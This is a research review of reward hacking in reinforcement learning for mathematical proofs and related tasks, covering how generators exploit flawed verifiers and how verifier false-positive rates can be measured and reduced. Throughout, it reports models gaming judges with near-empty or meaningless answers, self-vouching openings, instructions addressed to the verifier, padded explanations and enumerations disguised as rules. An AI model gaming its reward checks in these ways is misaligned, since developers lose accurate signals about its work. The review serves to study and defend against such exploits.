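The Chinese company MiniMax appears to have had a clear case of reward hacking in proof training. *How MiniMax Turned a Reward-Hacking Disaster Into Olympiad Gold* (2026), a podcast about the company's research, discusses an earlier run for its M2 model in which a single language model graded proofs against a rubric. The presenters suggest that a generator will learn to exploit any small weakness in such a judge, such as a slight preference for length or a confident tone. This is their intuition rather than a list of what the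 M2 generator learned. The podcast is a popular account of other people's research, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of the judge's scores with expert grades from several points in the run would be.

Generators also exploit the verifiers of formal proofs and agent tasks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) used the proof checker Lean, and its pass rate surged around the 80th training step because the model exploited loopholes in the checks surrounding Lean. *Gaia2* (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks such as searches, and the agent learned to write outputs that overwhelmed a language-model judge and led it to accept failures. An additional check on style stopped this.

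Rubric-based training in medicine and science is a closer parallel to grading proofs with marking schemes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained generators on rubric scores from one language model and compared these with the scores of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the reward rose sharply, while the stronger models' scores improved much less and then levelled off. The rate at which the verifier gave undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training for all three sizes of generator, so an error rate measured at the start would have greatly understated the rate at the end.

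A stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Mahmoud and colleagues also point to a failure that applying the rubric more accurately would not fix. Even strong rubric-based verifiers favoured some responses that judges without a rubric rated worse overall. The QED-Nano evaluator's complaints about generous marking schemes describe a similar problem. The panel's verdicts are a better reference than the training verifier's, but they can also be wrong because the panel consisted of language models too.

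### Checkers of mathematical answers

The best-documented example from mathematics concerns short final answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, studied verifiers that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. This is much easier than judging a proof, because the verifier only has to decide whether two expressions are equivalent.

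Rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of the correct ones. Huang and colleagues therefore had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected. They used this combination to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% when they used the rules alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the small language model on verification. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. But training the generator with this more accurate verifier gave worse results, with a best score of 55.6%, hardly better than with the rules alone.

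Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. In a separate test, GPT-4o's verdicts had agreed closely with those of human annotators. The reward and GPT-4o's grades stayed close together for about 450 training iterations, so a pilot run of 400 iterations would have missed what followed. The reward then surged, while GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply and the generator's benchmark scores collapsed. Most of the answers that the verifier wrongly accepted were either a single character or a long stretch of meaningless text.

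The researchers then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of suspicious wrong answers. The next table shows how often the small model accepted four of these kinds before and after fine-tuning.

| Kind of wrong answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Almost empty | 23.6% | 29.5% |
| Meaningless text | 20.8% | 10.6% |
| Opening words that vouch for the answer | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Instructions addressed to the verifier | 5.3% | 16.1% |

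The verifier was easy to deceive even before fine-tuning, yet no generator exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suggest that their generators were not strong enough. That explanation fits poorly with the fact that the generator learned to write meaningless text, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted only half as often. Chance may have partly determined which weakness the generator found. High acceptance rates in such a test show that exploitation is possible, but not which weakness a generator will exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines that question for language-model judges.

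Larger verifiers usually accepted fewer of the suspicious answers, though not always. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, while a version of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

A discriminative verifier, which writes no analysis, did best, and its reward always differed from GPT-4o's grades by less than 0.004. Huang and colleagues argue that misleading text can steer a written analysis, and they recommend discriminative verifiers for training. But comparing two short answers requires little reasoning, so a proof verifier that skips the analysis might resist meaningless text and still miss the gap in a plausible argument.

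### An experiment with an exact reward

GPT-4o can also be wrong, so every comparison of this kind is somewhat uncertain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's influential early study of over-optimisation (2022) had the same limitation, because it measured true quality with another learned reward model. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a task for which a program can calculate the true reward.

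Their task is to explain why a set of access-control rules allows or blocks a request. The rules use ten features, such as the user's role and the target of the request. The generator reads a decision and names the features responsible for it. The features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, few enough for a program to work out exactly which small sets of features are sufficient to determine each decision.

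The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The reward also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on several flawed versions of this reward while recording the exact reward.

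One flawed version, the sufficiency verifier, checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features did not lower the score. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, so its F₁ is about 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier would give it a perfect score.

The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. The table shows the results after 150 steps, with true scores on cases from rules the model had not seen.

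| Verifier used in training | Reward at the end of training | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward (two runs) | 0.932 and 0.887 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Checks only the decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Checks only recall | 1.000 | 0.692 |
| Checks only sufficiency (two runs) | 1.000 and 0.988 | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In its first run, the sufficiency verifier gave the model's explanations of unseen cases an average score of 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on length would have missed the padding with extra features.

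The reward alone did not distinguish good training from bad, because it ended at or near 1 both for the judge that did no harm and for the verifiers whose generators got worse. The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Almost every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the scores in a group were equal and the model learned nothing.

### The audit of the verifiers

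Arunkumar and colleagues also tested whether they could have predicted these outcomes. Their audit gives a verifier pairs of explanations with different true rewards and measures its selection error, the share of pairs in which it scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. The selection error was 0.504 for the verifier that checked only the decision, about the same as chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier. The audit also records whether a verifier's scores are too high or too low on average.

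The language-model judge had a selection error of only 0.090. At the start of training, it scored the model's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731, and the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit these inflated scores. But if a judge adds the same amount to every score, the extra cancels out within the group, and only ranking errors affect training. A proof grader that scores slightly too high is therefore not dangerous unless it inflates the scores of some kind of wrong proof more than others.

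In the first set of runs, the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward, roughly followed a simple formula:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with unequal scores

The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low, so an overly generous verifier did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking. This is probably because it rewards a bad habit that the generator can learn, whereas an overly strict one mostly withholds rewards for good work.

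The effect was smaller when the researchers repeated the work with different software, hardware and models. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Several planned tests failed to explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

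The good result for the language-model judge is the one most likely to mislead a reader interested in proofs, because it comes from a single run and the judge's task was easy. The judge identified the features that an explanation cites, and a program calculated whether those features mattered. A proof verifier has to make the second kind of judgement itself.

### Stronger generators and harder problems

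A flawed verifier may appear safe with one generator and fail with a better one. In one of Arunkumar and colleagues' repeated experiments, a model that started with a true score of 0.672 lost only 0.017 with the sufficiency verifier, within the margin of error. After extra preparation raised its starting score to 0.764, it lost 0.087. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites earlier work in which models abruptly began to exploit a badly specified reward as they became more capable.

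Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar pattern in logic puzzles. A model sees descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that decides which ones travel east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains one by one. Such a list passes a checker that tests only whether the output classifies the given trains correctly. It fails if the checker renames the trains first, while a real rule still works.

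GPT-5-mini produced none of these lists when given little time to reason, 32 when given a medium amount, and 84 when given a large amount. Across all the models, 458 of the 498 lists came from the harder half of the puzzles. Models trained without verifiable rewards produced none, but they differ from GPT-5-mini in many other ways, so this comparison does not establish that verifiable rewards were the cause.

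Helff and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker that supplied the reward. The gap between the lax and strict checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing for the copy trained with the lax checker, but stayed near zero for the other copy.

GPT-5 wrote some of its lists in the form of a rule, which Helff and colleagues take as a sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. Selection could also produce this form without such pressure, since a list written as a rule earns the same reward as a plain one. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and its stricter checker, which renames the objects in a puzzle, would not work for proofs. Renaming the objects in a proof leaves its errors in place, so a proof verifier needs some other way to become stricter.

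## What lowers the false-positive rate, and at what cost?

The simplest way to lower the false-positive rate (FPR) is to check each proof several times and accept it only if every check accepts it. This helps much less than it would if the checks were independent, because a verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Marking schemes and reference proofs help some verifiers, but they exist only for problems that someone has already solved. Most of these methods reject more correct proofs or need more computation.

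### One rejection is enough

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, assume that a verifier finds the error in a plausible proof only some of the time. They therefore reject a proof if any one of several passes reports an error, a rule they call pessimistic verification.

A majority vote misses errors that only a minority of passes catch. Suppose that the passes are independent and each has a 30% chance of catching a certain error. With five passes, the pessimistic rule, which rejects a proof if any pass finds an error, catches it 83% of the time. A majority vote catches it only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single pass. But the pessimistic rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each pass wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time, five passes reject it 41% of the time under the pessimistic rule and about 1% under a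 majority vote.

In general, if a single pass has rates TPR and FPR and the errors of k passes are independent, the pessimistic rule gives

TPR after k passes = TPR^k

FPR after k passes = FPR^k

Requiring a proof to pass several independent gradings lowers both the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), but a rate close to 1 falls slowly. With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% per grading, requiring four passes lowers the TPR to 81% and the FPR to 0.8%.

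Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with the pessimistic rule on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. Adding passes hardly changed the results of majority voting but kept improving those of the pessimistic rule.

### Closer reading instead of more readings

The researchers tried three versions of the rule. The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof. The vertical version splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and checks each chunk separately for errors, with the whole proof provided as context.

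The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof as soon as a check finds an error. With three levels, it needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and a proof with an obvious flaw needs only one.

The table compares the simple and progressive versions with a single ordinary check. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and the true-negative rate, so it is high only if both are. The token counts weight input tokens less because they are cheaper.

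| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Cost per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | Simple, 12 checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, 3 levels | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B | Simple, 12 checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, 3 levels | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

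The progressive version performed nearly as well as 12 full checks, or slightly better, at a fifth to a third of the cost. On all 1,000 solutions, it lowered GPT-5-mini's FPR from about 34% (calculated from the published TPR and balanced F1) to 18%, but it also lowered the TPR from 92% to 85%. The benchmark counted only solutions with full marks as correct, so some of these false positives may be proofs that lost a single point.

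The real loss of correct proofs may be smaller than seven points. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected although the benchmark labelled them correct. They judged that 10 contained a critical error the original graders had missed, 6 contained a minor error, and 4 had been rejected on unfounded objections. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded, so a weak verifier does lose correct proofs this way. But the researchers were reviewing their own method's rejections and did not look for label errors among the proofs it accepted, so the review could only make the method look better.

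They also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempt the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by revising its proofs in response to the verifier's objections, and marked the final proofs by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with 12 full checks and 22 with a four-level progressive check. They ran each method only once, so chance could explain some of the difference. Two problems earned 0 points under every method. The researchers counted the cost of each run until the verifier accepted a proof, which suggests that proofs worth 0 points sometimes passed every check.

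### Eight passes by one verifier

Kong and colleagues used the simple version for the verifier they trained to grade AdvancedMathBench. It reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes accept it. They measured its error rates with one pass and with eight on 94 held-out proofs, so the formula for independent passes can be tested against their results.

| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
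| One pass, measured | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| Eight passes, predicted if independent | 19% | under 0.001% |
| Eight passes, measured | 79.4% | 15.0% |

The prediction fails for both rates. The published percentages fit a split of 34 correct and 60 wrong proofs. If the eight passes were independent, the verifier would have accepted about 7 of the correct proofs and none of the wrong ones, but it accepted 27 correct proofs and 9 wrong ones. With only 60 wrong proofs, the true FPR could plausibly be from 8% to 26%, but the formula's prediction is far below that range.

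The passes are not independent, because the same model reads the same proof each time. It nearly always catches the error in some wrong proofs and nearly always misses it in others. Suppose the verifier accepts 15% of the wrong proofs on every pass and accepts each of the others about 9% of the time. The FPR is then 23% with one pass and 15% with eight, matching the measured rates. Two passes would already lower it to 16%, and 64 would still leave it at 15%.

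Other patterns fit the figures too, but they all have the same effect. If q is the chance that a pass accepts a particular proof, the share of proofs that all k passes accept is the average of q^k, which is never lower than the k-th power of the average of q. Both the FPR and the TPR therefore fall most when the passes are independent. Correlation between passes means that fewer wrong proofs are filtered out, but also that fewer correct ones are lost, which is why the TPR fell by only two points.

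Running the verifier repeatedly removes its chance errors but not its systematic ones. This is a serious limitation in reinforcement learning because the systematic errors are the ones a generator can learn to exploit. Even before the generator exploits them, the gain on hard problems is modest. If 5% of a generator's proofs are correct, eight passes at these rates would raise precision from 16% to 22%.

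### How training moved both error rates

Repeated checking was the last of several changes to this verifier. The next table shows the effect of each on the same 94 proofs. The last column is the TPR minus the FPR, so higher is better.

| Verifier | TPR | FPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 48.4% | 27.7 |
| Trained on the verdict alone | 65.5% | 32.7% | 32.8 |
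| Trained on the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 27.9% | 38.2 |
| With extra expert labels | 56.8% | 20.2% | 36.6 |
| With repaired proofs | 81.4% | 23.0% | 58.4 |
| With eight passes | 79.4% | 15.0% | 64.4 |

The second and third rows compare two rewards. The first depended only on whether the verdict was right. The second also depended on how well the verifier's reasons matched the experts' notes, and was 1 for a full match, 0.75 or 0.5 for weaker ones, and 0 for a wrong verdict. Rewarding the reasons too lowered the FPR by almost five points more than rewarding the verdict alone, without lowering the TPR.

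Kong and colleagues then had experts label more proofs, choosing ones that got different verdicts when the verifier graded them repeatedly. Most of these proofs were wrong. The FPR fell by another 8 points, but the TPR fell by 9, so the verifier had mainly become more likely to reject any proof.

The largest improvement came from adding correct proofs to the training set. The researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggested corrections. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 and were added as correct examples. The TPR rose by almost 25 points, while the FPR rose by only 3. A repaired proof closely resembles its flawed original, so the pair may have taught the verifier to look for the flaw itself, although the researchers did not test this explanation. The models that checked the repairs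 also accept many wrong proofs, so some of the added examples probably still contained errors.

On this set, the final verifier accepted 15% of the wrong proofs and 79% of the correct ones, compared with 20% and 63% for GPT-5.5. The test may overstate the verifier's accuracy for two reasons. The grading pipeline gives the trained verifier a reference solution, which the benchmark's ordinary verification task does not provide. Also, although the 94 proofs were new to the verifier, it had probably seen other proofs of some of the same problems.

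### Sixty-four passes in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues used many more passes to search for proofs of contest problems, with a single model writing and checking the proofs. The search starts with 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each. In every round, it takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, favouring those that report a fault. The model writes a revised proof from each pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

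Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proof of each problem.

| Contest | Problems | Fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 6 | 5 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | 4 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 12 | 11 | 98.3% |

The 20 fully correct proofs passed all 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically pointed out the real faults in its own proofs. A proof that passes all 64 checks is therefore probably correct, at least on contest problems of this kind. But the sample is small, and even if no wrong proof passed every check, 20 correct out of 20 would be consistent with a true precision as low as about 86%.

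This looks much better than the result for eight passes on AdvancedMathBench, but the experts' grades measure precision, not the share of wrong proofs in the search that passed. Kong and colleagues measured the false-positive rate directly, and chose proofs that were hard to judge.

A long search also makes a false positive more likely on a problem the model can't solve. Each round produces 512 revised proofs, or about 8,000 over 16 rounds. If one proof in a thousand contains a flaw that the verifier always misses, the search will almost certainly produce at least one such proof, and checking it 64 times will not catch the flaw.

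Under a strict rule, a single false alarm can also cause a correct proof to be rejected. To reduce this risk when they automated the labelling of new training proofs for the verifier, Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each proof many times and counted a reported fault only if a majority of meta-verification passes confirmed it. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score that any analysis had given a proof, the proof received that score. If no fault was confirmed, it received full marks. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. They report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. If every analysis misses the errors in a flawed proof, however, the proof still gets full marks and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

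### Marking schemes and reference proofs

A marking scheme or a reference proof gives a verifier new information about the problem, while repeated readings by the same verifier do not. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this information helps and introduced ProofBench, a test set that the developers of Proof-RM and QED-Nano also used. Three models wrote its 435 proofs of 145 competition problems, and experts marked each proof out of seven. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of these schemes to be reasonable.

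Six models then graded the proofs with different kinds of help. The table shows how many points too high their marks were on average. A negative number means the marks were too low on average.

| Grader | No help | Reference proof | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
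| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Marking schemes accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the reference proof to the scheme raised the marks every grader gave, but made only o3's average more accurate.

The help made graders stricter, but it also made o3 better at telling weak proofs from strong ones, which lowering every mark by the same amount would not do. Without help, o3 gave weak proofs (worth 0 to 2 points) 1.7 points too many on average. With both kinds of help, it gave strong proofs (worth 5 to 7 points) 0.8 points more than it had without help.

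Some of the gain from a marking scheme may come from the grader using the same scheme as the experts who set the correct marks. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its marks became less accurate. With a scheme, the best grader still systematically gave too much credit to proofs that followed the scheme's structure or used sophisticated-looking methods, even when their central claims were false, so a generator trained on its marks could learn to do both.

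Mahdavi and colleagues found that marking schemes helped less consistently. The next table shows how adding a scheme to the prompt changed two verifiers' results on ProofBench and on the 204 competition proofs described earlier. The changes in FPR are calculated from the published precision and TPR, as before.

| Verifier | Test set | TPR without scheme | TPR with scheme | Relative change in FPR |
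|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | ProofBench | 91% | 85% | 61% lower |
| gpt-oss-120b | ProofBench | 79% | 80% | 29% lower |
| Qwen3-30B | Competition proofs | 100% | 100% | 8% lower |
| gpt-oss-120b | Competition proofs | 99% | 100% | 9% higher |

The scheme clearly helped on ProofBench but made little difference on the competition proofs. The researchers concluded that the overall gain was not significant. In the earlier test with the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, even GPT-5 still accepted wrong proofs when it had a correct one to compare them with.

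Mahdavi and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B verifiers with and without marking schemes. On the competition proofs, the verifier trained and tested with schemes had almost twice the FPR of the one trained and tested without them. The best result came from training without schemes and adding them only at test time, which lowered the FPR by about a fifth compared with using none. A verifier that always has a scheme in training may learn to tick off the scheme's items instead of checking the argument, but the experiment does not establish this.

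Marking schemes and reference proofs are also hard to provide for open problems, which have no known solution. Ma and colleagues, for example, generated their schemes from known solutions. Shao and colleagues therefore trained their verifier to work without a reference, arguing that people can find faults in a proof without knowing a correct one. This limit matters less when training a generator, because the training problems can be ones already solved. QED-Nano was trained using marking schemes for about 5,000 such problems. Even then, a scheme based on one solution is a poor guide to grading a proof that uses a different approach.

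### Several judges and single steps

A different model might catch mistakes that one model keeps repeating. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this by averaging the scores of different judge models to pick the best of eight proofs. The combination usually did no better than the best single judge. The exception was a small model they had trained on the same collection of proofs as the test set, so its advantage may not carry over to other proofs. Adding judgements from the same model stopped helping after about 32 per proof, as one would expect once the chance errors have averaged out.

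On ProofBench, Ma and colleagues found a similarly modest gain from repeated grading. Taking the median of five marks from o3 reduced its average error from 0.98 points to 0.93. Having the model list errors before assigning a mark helped the weaker o4-mini but made o3 less accurate.

Choosing among analyses worked better than averaging verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues noticed that a model often finds the mistake in at least one of several attempts, so they had it compare its analyses and choose the best one. For gpt-oss-120b on the competition proofs, this raised precision from 46% to 54% and lowered the TPR from 99% to 91%, which implies that the FPR fell by about a third. Unlike the pessimistic rule, this method can accept a proof despite an unfounded objection.

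They also had the model divide each proof into steps, judge each step separately, and accept the proof only if every step passed. On ProofBench, gpt-oss-120b's precision rose from 74% to 89%, but its true-positive rate fell from 79% to 36% and its overall accuracy from 89% to 85%. They concluded that this method does not improve performance.

That conclusion depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The published figures imply that about 22% of the proofs were correct and that the FPR fell from about 8% to about 1%. If only 5% of a generator's proofs were correct, and the judges' error rates stayed the same, switching from whole-proof to step-wise judging would raise precision from 34% to 61%. By the earlier formula for random errors, GRPO's update would keep 48% of its ideal size with whole-proof judging and 45% with step-wise judging, so the two would be about equally useful for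 training. Step-wise judging would be the better choice only if it also removed systematic errors, which nobody has measured.

Step-wise judging resembles the vertical version of pessimistic verification, but the progressive version rejected far fewer correct proofs than step-wise judging did. The number of checks probably matters. If a correct proof has 20 steps and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it has only a 36% chance of passing every check. Progressive checking with three levels uses at most seven checks. Huang and colleagues also told the model to ignore minor errors that are easy to fix.

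### The cost of a training step

Extra checks use more compute in training than in a single search, because the verifier has to grade every proof the generator writes. A training step with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, for example, produces 1,024 proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues recorded an average of 12,650 tokens per judgement for gpt-oss-120b on ProofBench, which gives the following totals.

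| Passes per proof | Verifier calls per training step | Tokens per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 13 million |
| 8 | 8,192 | 104 million |
| 64 | 65,536 | 829 million |

A training run of 500 steps with 64 passes would need almost 33 million calls. Using 64 passes is therefore much harder to justify in training than for a few dozen contest problems, where it is reasonable.

Running the passes one after another avoids much of this computation, because checking can stop at the first rejection. If the AdvancedMathBench verifier follows the simple pattern described above, with a similar one for correct proofs, and 5% of the proofs are correct, a limit of eight passes requires about 2.4 passes per proof on average, or roughly 2,400 calls per step. This takes longer than running the passes in parallel, since a proof that is never rejected goes through eight checks in a row.

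Progressive checking saves money in a similar way. At the prices Huang and colleagues paid for GPT-5-mini, grading 1,024 proofs would cost about $6 with one check, $15 with three progressive levels and $73 with 12 full checks. Including a marking scheme in the prompt can also reduce the number of tokens a grader uses. On ProofBench, gpt-oss-120b used 6,672 tokens per judgement with a marking scheme, about half as many as without one.

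## How can errors be caught before and during training?

Before training, developers can test how well a verifier ranks their generator's proofs and which incorrect proofs it accepts. During training, the verifier's scores don't show the errors it misses, so someone has to check a sample of accepted proofs by other means. Human experts are the most trustworthy checkers, but they can read only a small share of the proofs.

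### Choosing a grader by relative scores

QED-Nano learned to write proofs from marks given by GPT-OSS-20B. Qu and colleagues chose this grader by comparing candidates on two sets of solutions. The first set had 438 human-graded solutions to 22 competition problems. For the second, they drew 60 problems at random from their training data, had two Qwen3 models write solutions, and used Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference.

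They looked at how each mark compared with the average for the same problem. If r is the candidate grader's mark for a solution, r* is the reference mark, and the averages cover all solutions to one problem, then

relative error = average of |(r − average r) − (r* − average r*)|

This measure, like GRPO's advantages, does not change if a grader gives every proof of a problem one point too many. The table shows this for four invented proofs of one problem.

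| Grader | Marks | Marks minus their average | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 0, −2, −2 | 0 |
| One point too generous | 7, 3, 1, 1 | 4, 0, −2, −2 | 0 |
| Halves every mark | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Same mark for every proof | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Wrongly accepts the last proof | 6, 2, 0, 6 | 2.5, −1.5, −3.5, 2.5 | 2.25 |

The grader that halves every mark is also harmless, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the halving. Its error on the measure is still 1.

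Qu and colleagues compared GPT-OSS-20B's grades with human marks under five prompts. Its relative error ranged from 1.21 to 1.57 points and was lowest when the prompt told it to follow the marking scheme strictly. On the training problems, its error was 1.19, compared with 1.16 for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. They chose the smaller model because it was faster and cheaper. Giving it a reference proof raised its error slightly, to 1.26, so they left the proof out.

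An error of 1.2 is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the error of a grader that gives every proof the same mark. That grader has an error of 2 in the table, but its error would be close to zero on problems where nearly every attempt fails. Qu and colleagues do not report this baseline for their two sets.

The measure is also poor at detecting systematic false positives. If a grader made the mistake in the last row on one problem in 20 and otherwise matched the reference, its average error would be only about 0.11, less than the gap between the best two prompts. The test solutions also came from models that had not yet trained on the grader's marks, so a flaw that was rare at that stage hardly affected the result. If Gemini and GPT-OSS-20B both accepted the same wrong proof, the measure would count it as agreement.

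Ospanov and colleagues measure bias, the average of the model's mark minus the expert's mark. Bias shows whether a grader is generous or strict overall, but it doesn't distinguish harmless generosity from dangerous errors. In the table, it is +1 for the grader that is one point too generous and +1.5 for the one that wrongly accepts a proof. Developers therefore also need to know how often a grader gives high marks to proofs that experts consider wrong, preferably for each kind of flaw.

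### Predicting which weakness a generator will find

A weakness matters in training only if the generator writes the kind of wrong answer that triggers it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines the two conditions in a quantity called exposure, the number of rewards a pattern should collect per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × the verifier's FPR on that pattern

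Suppose a generator writes 1,024 proofs per step. If one proof in 10,000 cites an invented theorem and the verifier accepts 90% of these, it accepts an average of about 0.09 such proofs per step. If 3% of the proofs skip a hard computation and the verifier accepts 20% of these, it accepts about 6 per step. Proofs that skip the computation therefore earn far more rewards, even though the verifier catches a larger share of them.

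The researchers tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using a generator with 1.5 billion parameters and seven language-model judges. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol or an unsupported claim to be correct. The generator wrote these by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates.

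The generator learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. All 12 runs used problems that the generator rarely solved. On these problems, the advantage of an accepted worthless answer was about 2.6 times as large as on easier ones.

The results also help explain why the verifier that Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned failed in training, while the less accurate model it came from did not. In the new experiments, generators exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

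Blocking the most exposed pattern delayed exploitation only briefly. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the first exploited pattern, the generator began to exploit another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure also predicts only which pattern the generator exploits first. Once one pattern fills most of a group, its advantage shrinks, and a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can replace it.

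Counting the patterns would be the difficult part for proofs, because a grader has to understand a proof to recognise that it skips its hardest step, whereas a simple rule can recognise a lone symbol. The study also used planted patterns, so it does not show how well exposure predicts exploitation of flaws that arise naturally.

### Finding the weak spots before training

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audits naturally occurring errors using short programming tasks. Each task comes with about three tests, and a later project added about 105 more. Before training, Zhang had a model write 16 programs for each task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward.

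The audit located the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between its score for each task and the amount of false-positive reward the task produced in training. Two other small models gave similar results.

But these errors did little measurable damage. After 400 steps, the model scored only 0.20 percentage points lower on new tasks than a copy trained with the extra tests, and the analysis makes a loss above 0.75 points unlikely. The false positives inflated the reward by about 8 points but did not become more common during training. Zhang also checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests. About 48% contained a confirmed bug, so the raw count of false positives probably included some programs that failed only because the tests were faulty.

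This seems to conflict with the idea that repeated errors are dangerous. One possible explanation is that each of these false positives was specific to one task, so it could not spread to others as a habit of skipping computations can. The models were also small and the runs short.

Proofs can be audited in a similar way, with a second grader in place of the extra tests. Qu and colleagues already had suitable data. To estimate the difficulty of their training problems, they had the original model attempt each one 128 times and GPT-OSS-20B grade the attempts. A stronger grader could have rechecked the attempts with high marks and identified the problems on which GPT-OSS-20B most often gave high marks to flawed proofs. The developers could then have removed those problems or improved their marking schemes.

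### How many proofs are enough?

If a verifier's true FPR is f and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects all n wrong proofs in a test is (1 − f)^n. For f = 1%, this chance falls below 5% when n reaches 299. Rejecting all of about 300 wrong proofs is therefore enough to show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%. Each wrong proof the verifier accepts raises the number required.

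| To put the FPR below | No acceptances | One acceptance | Two acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

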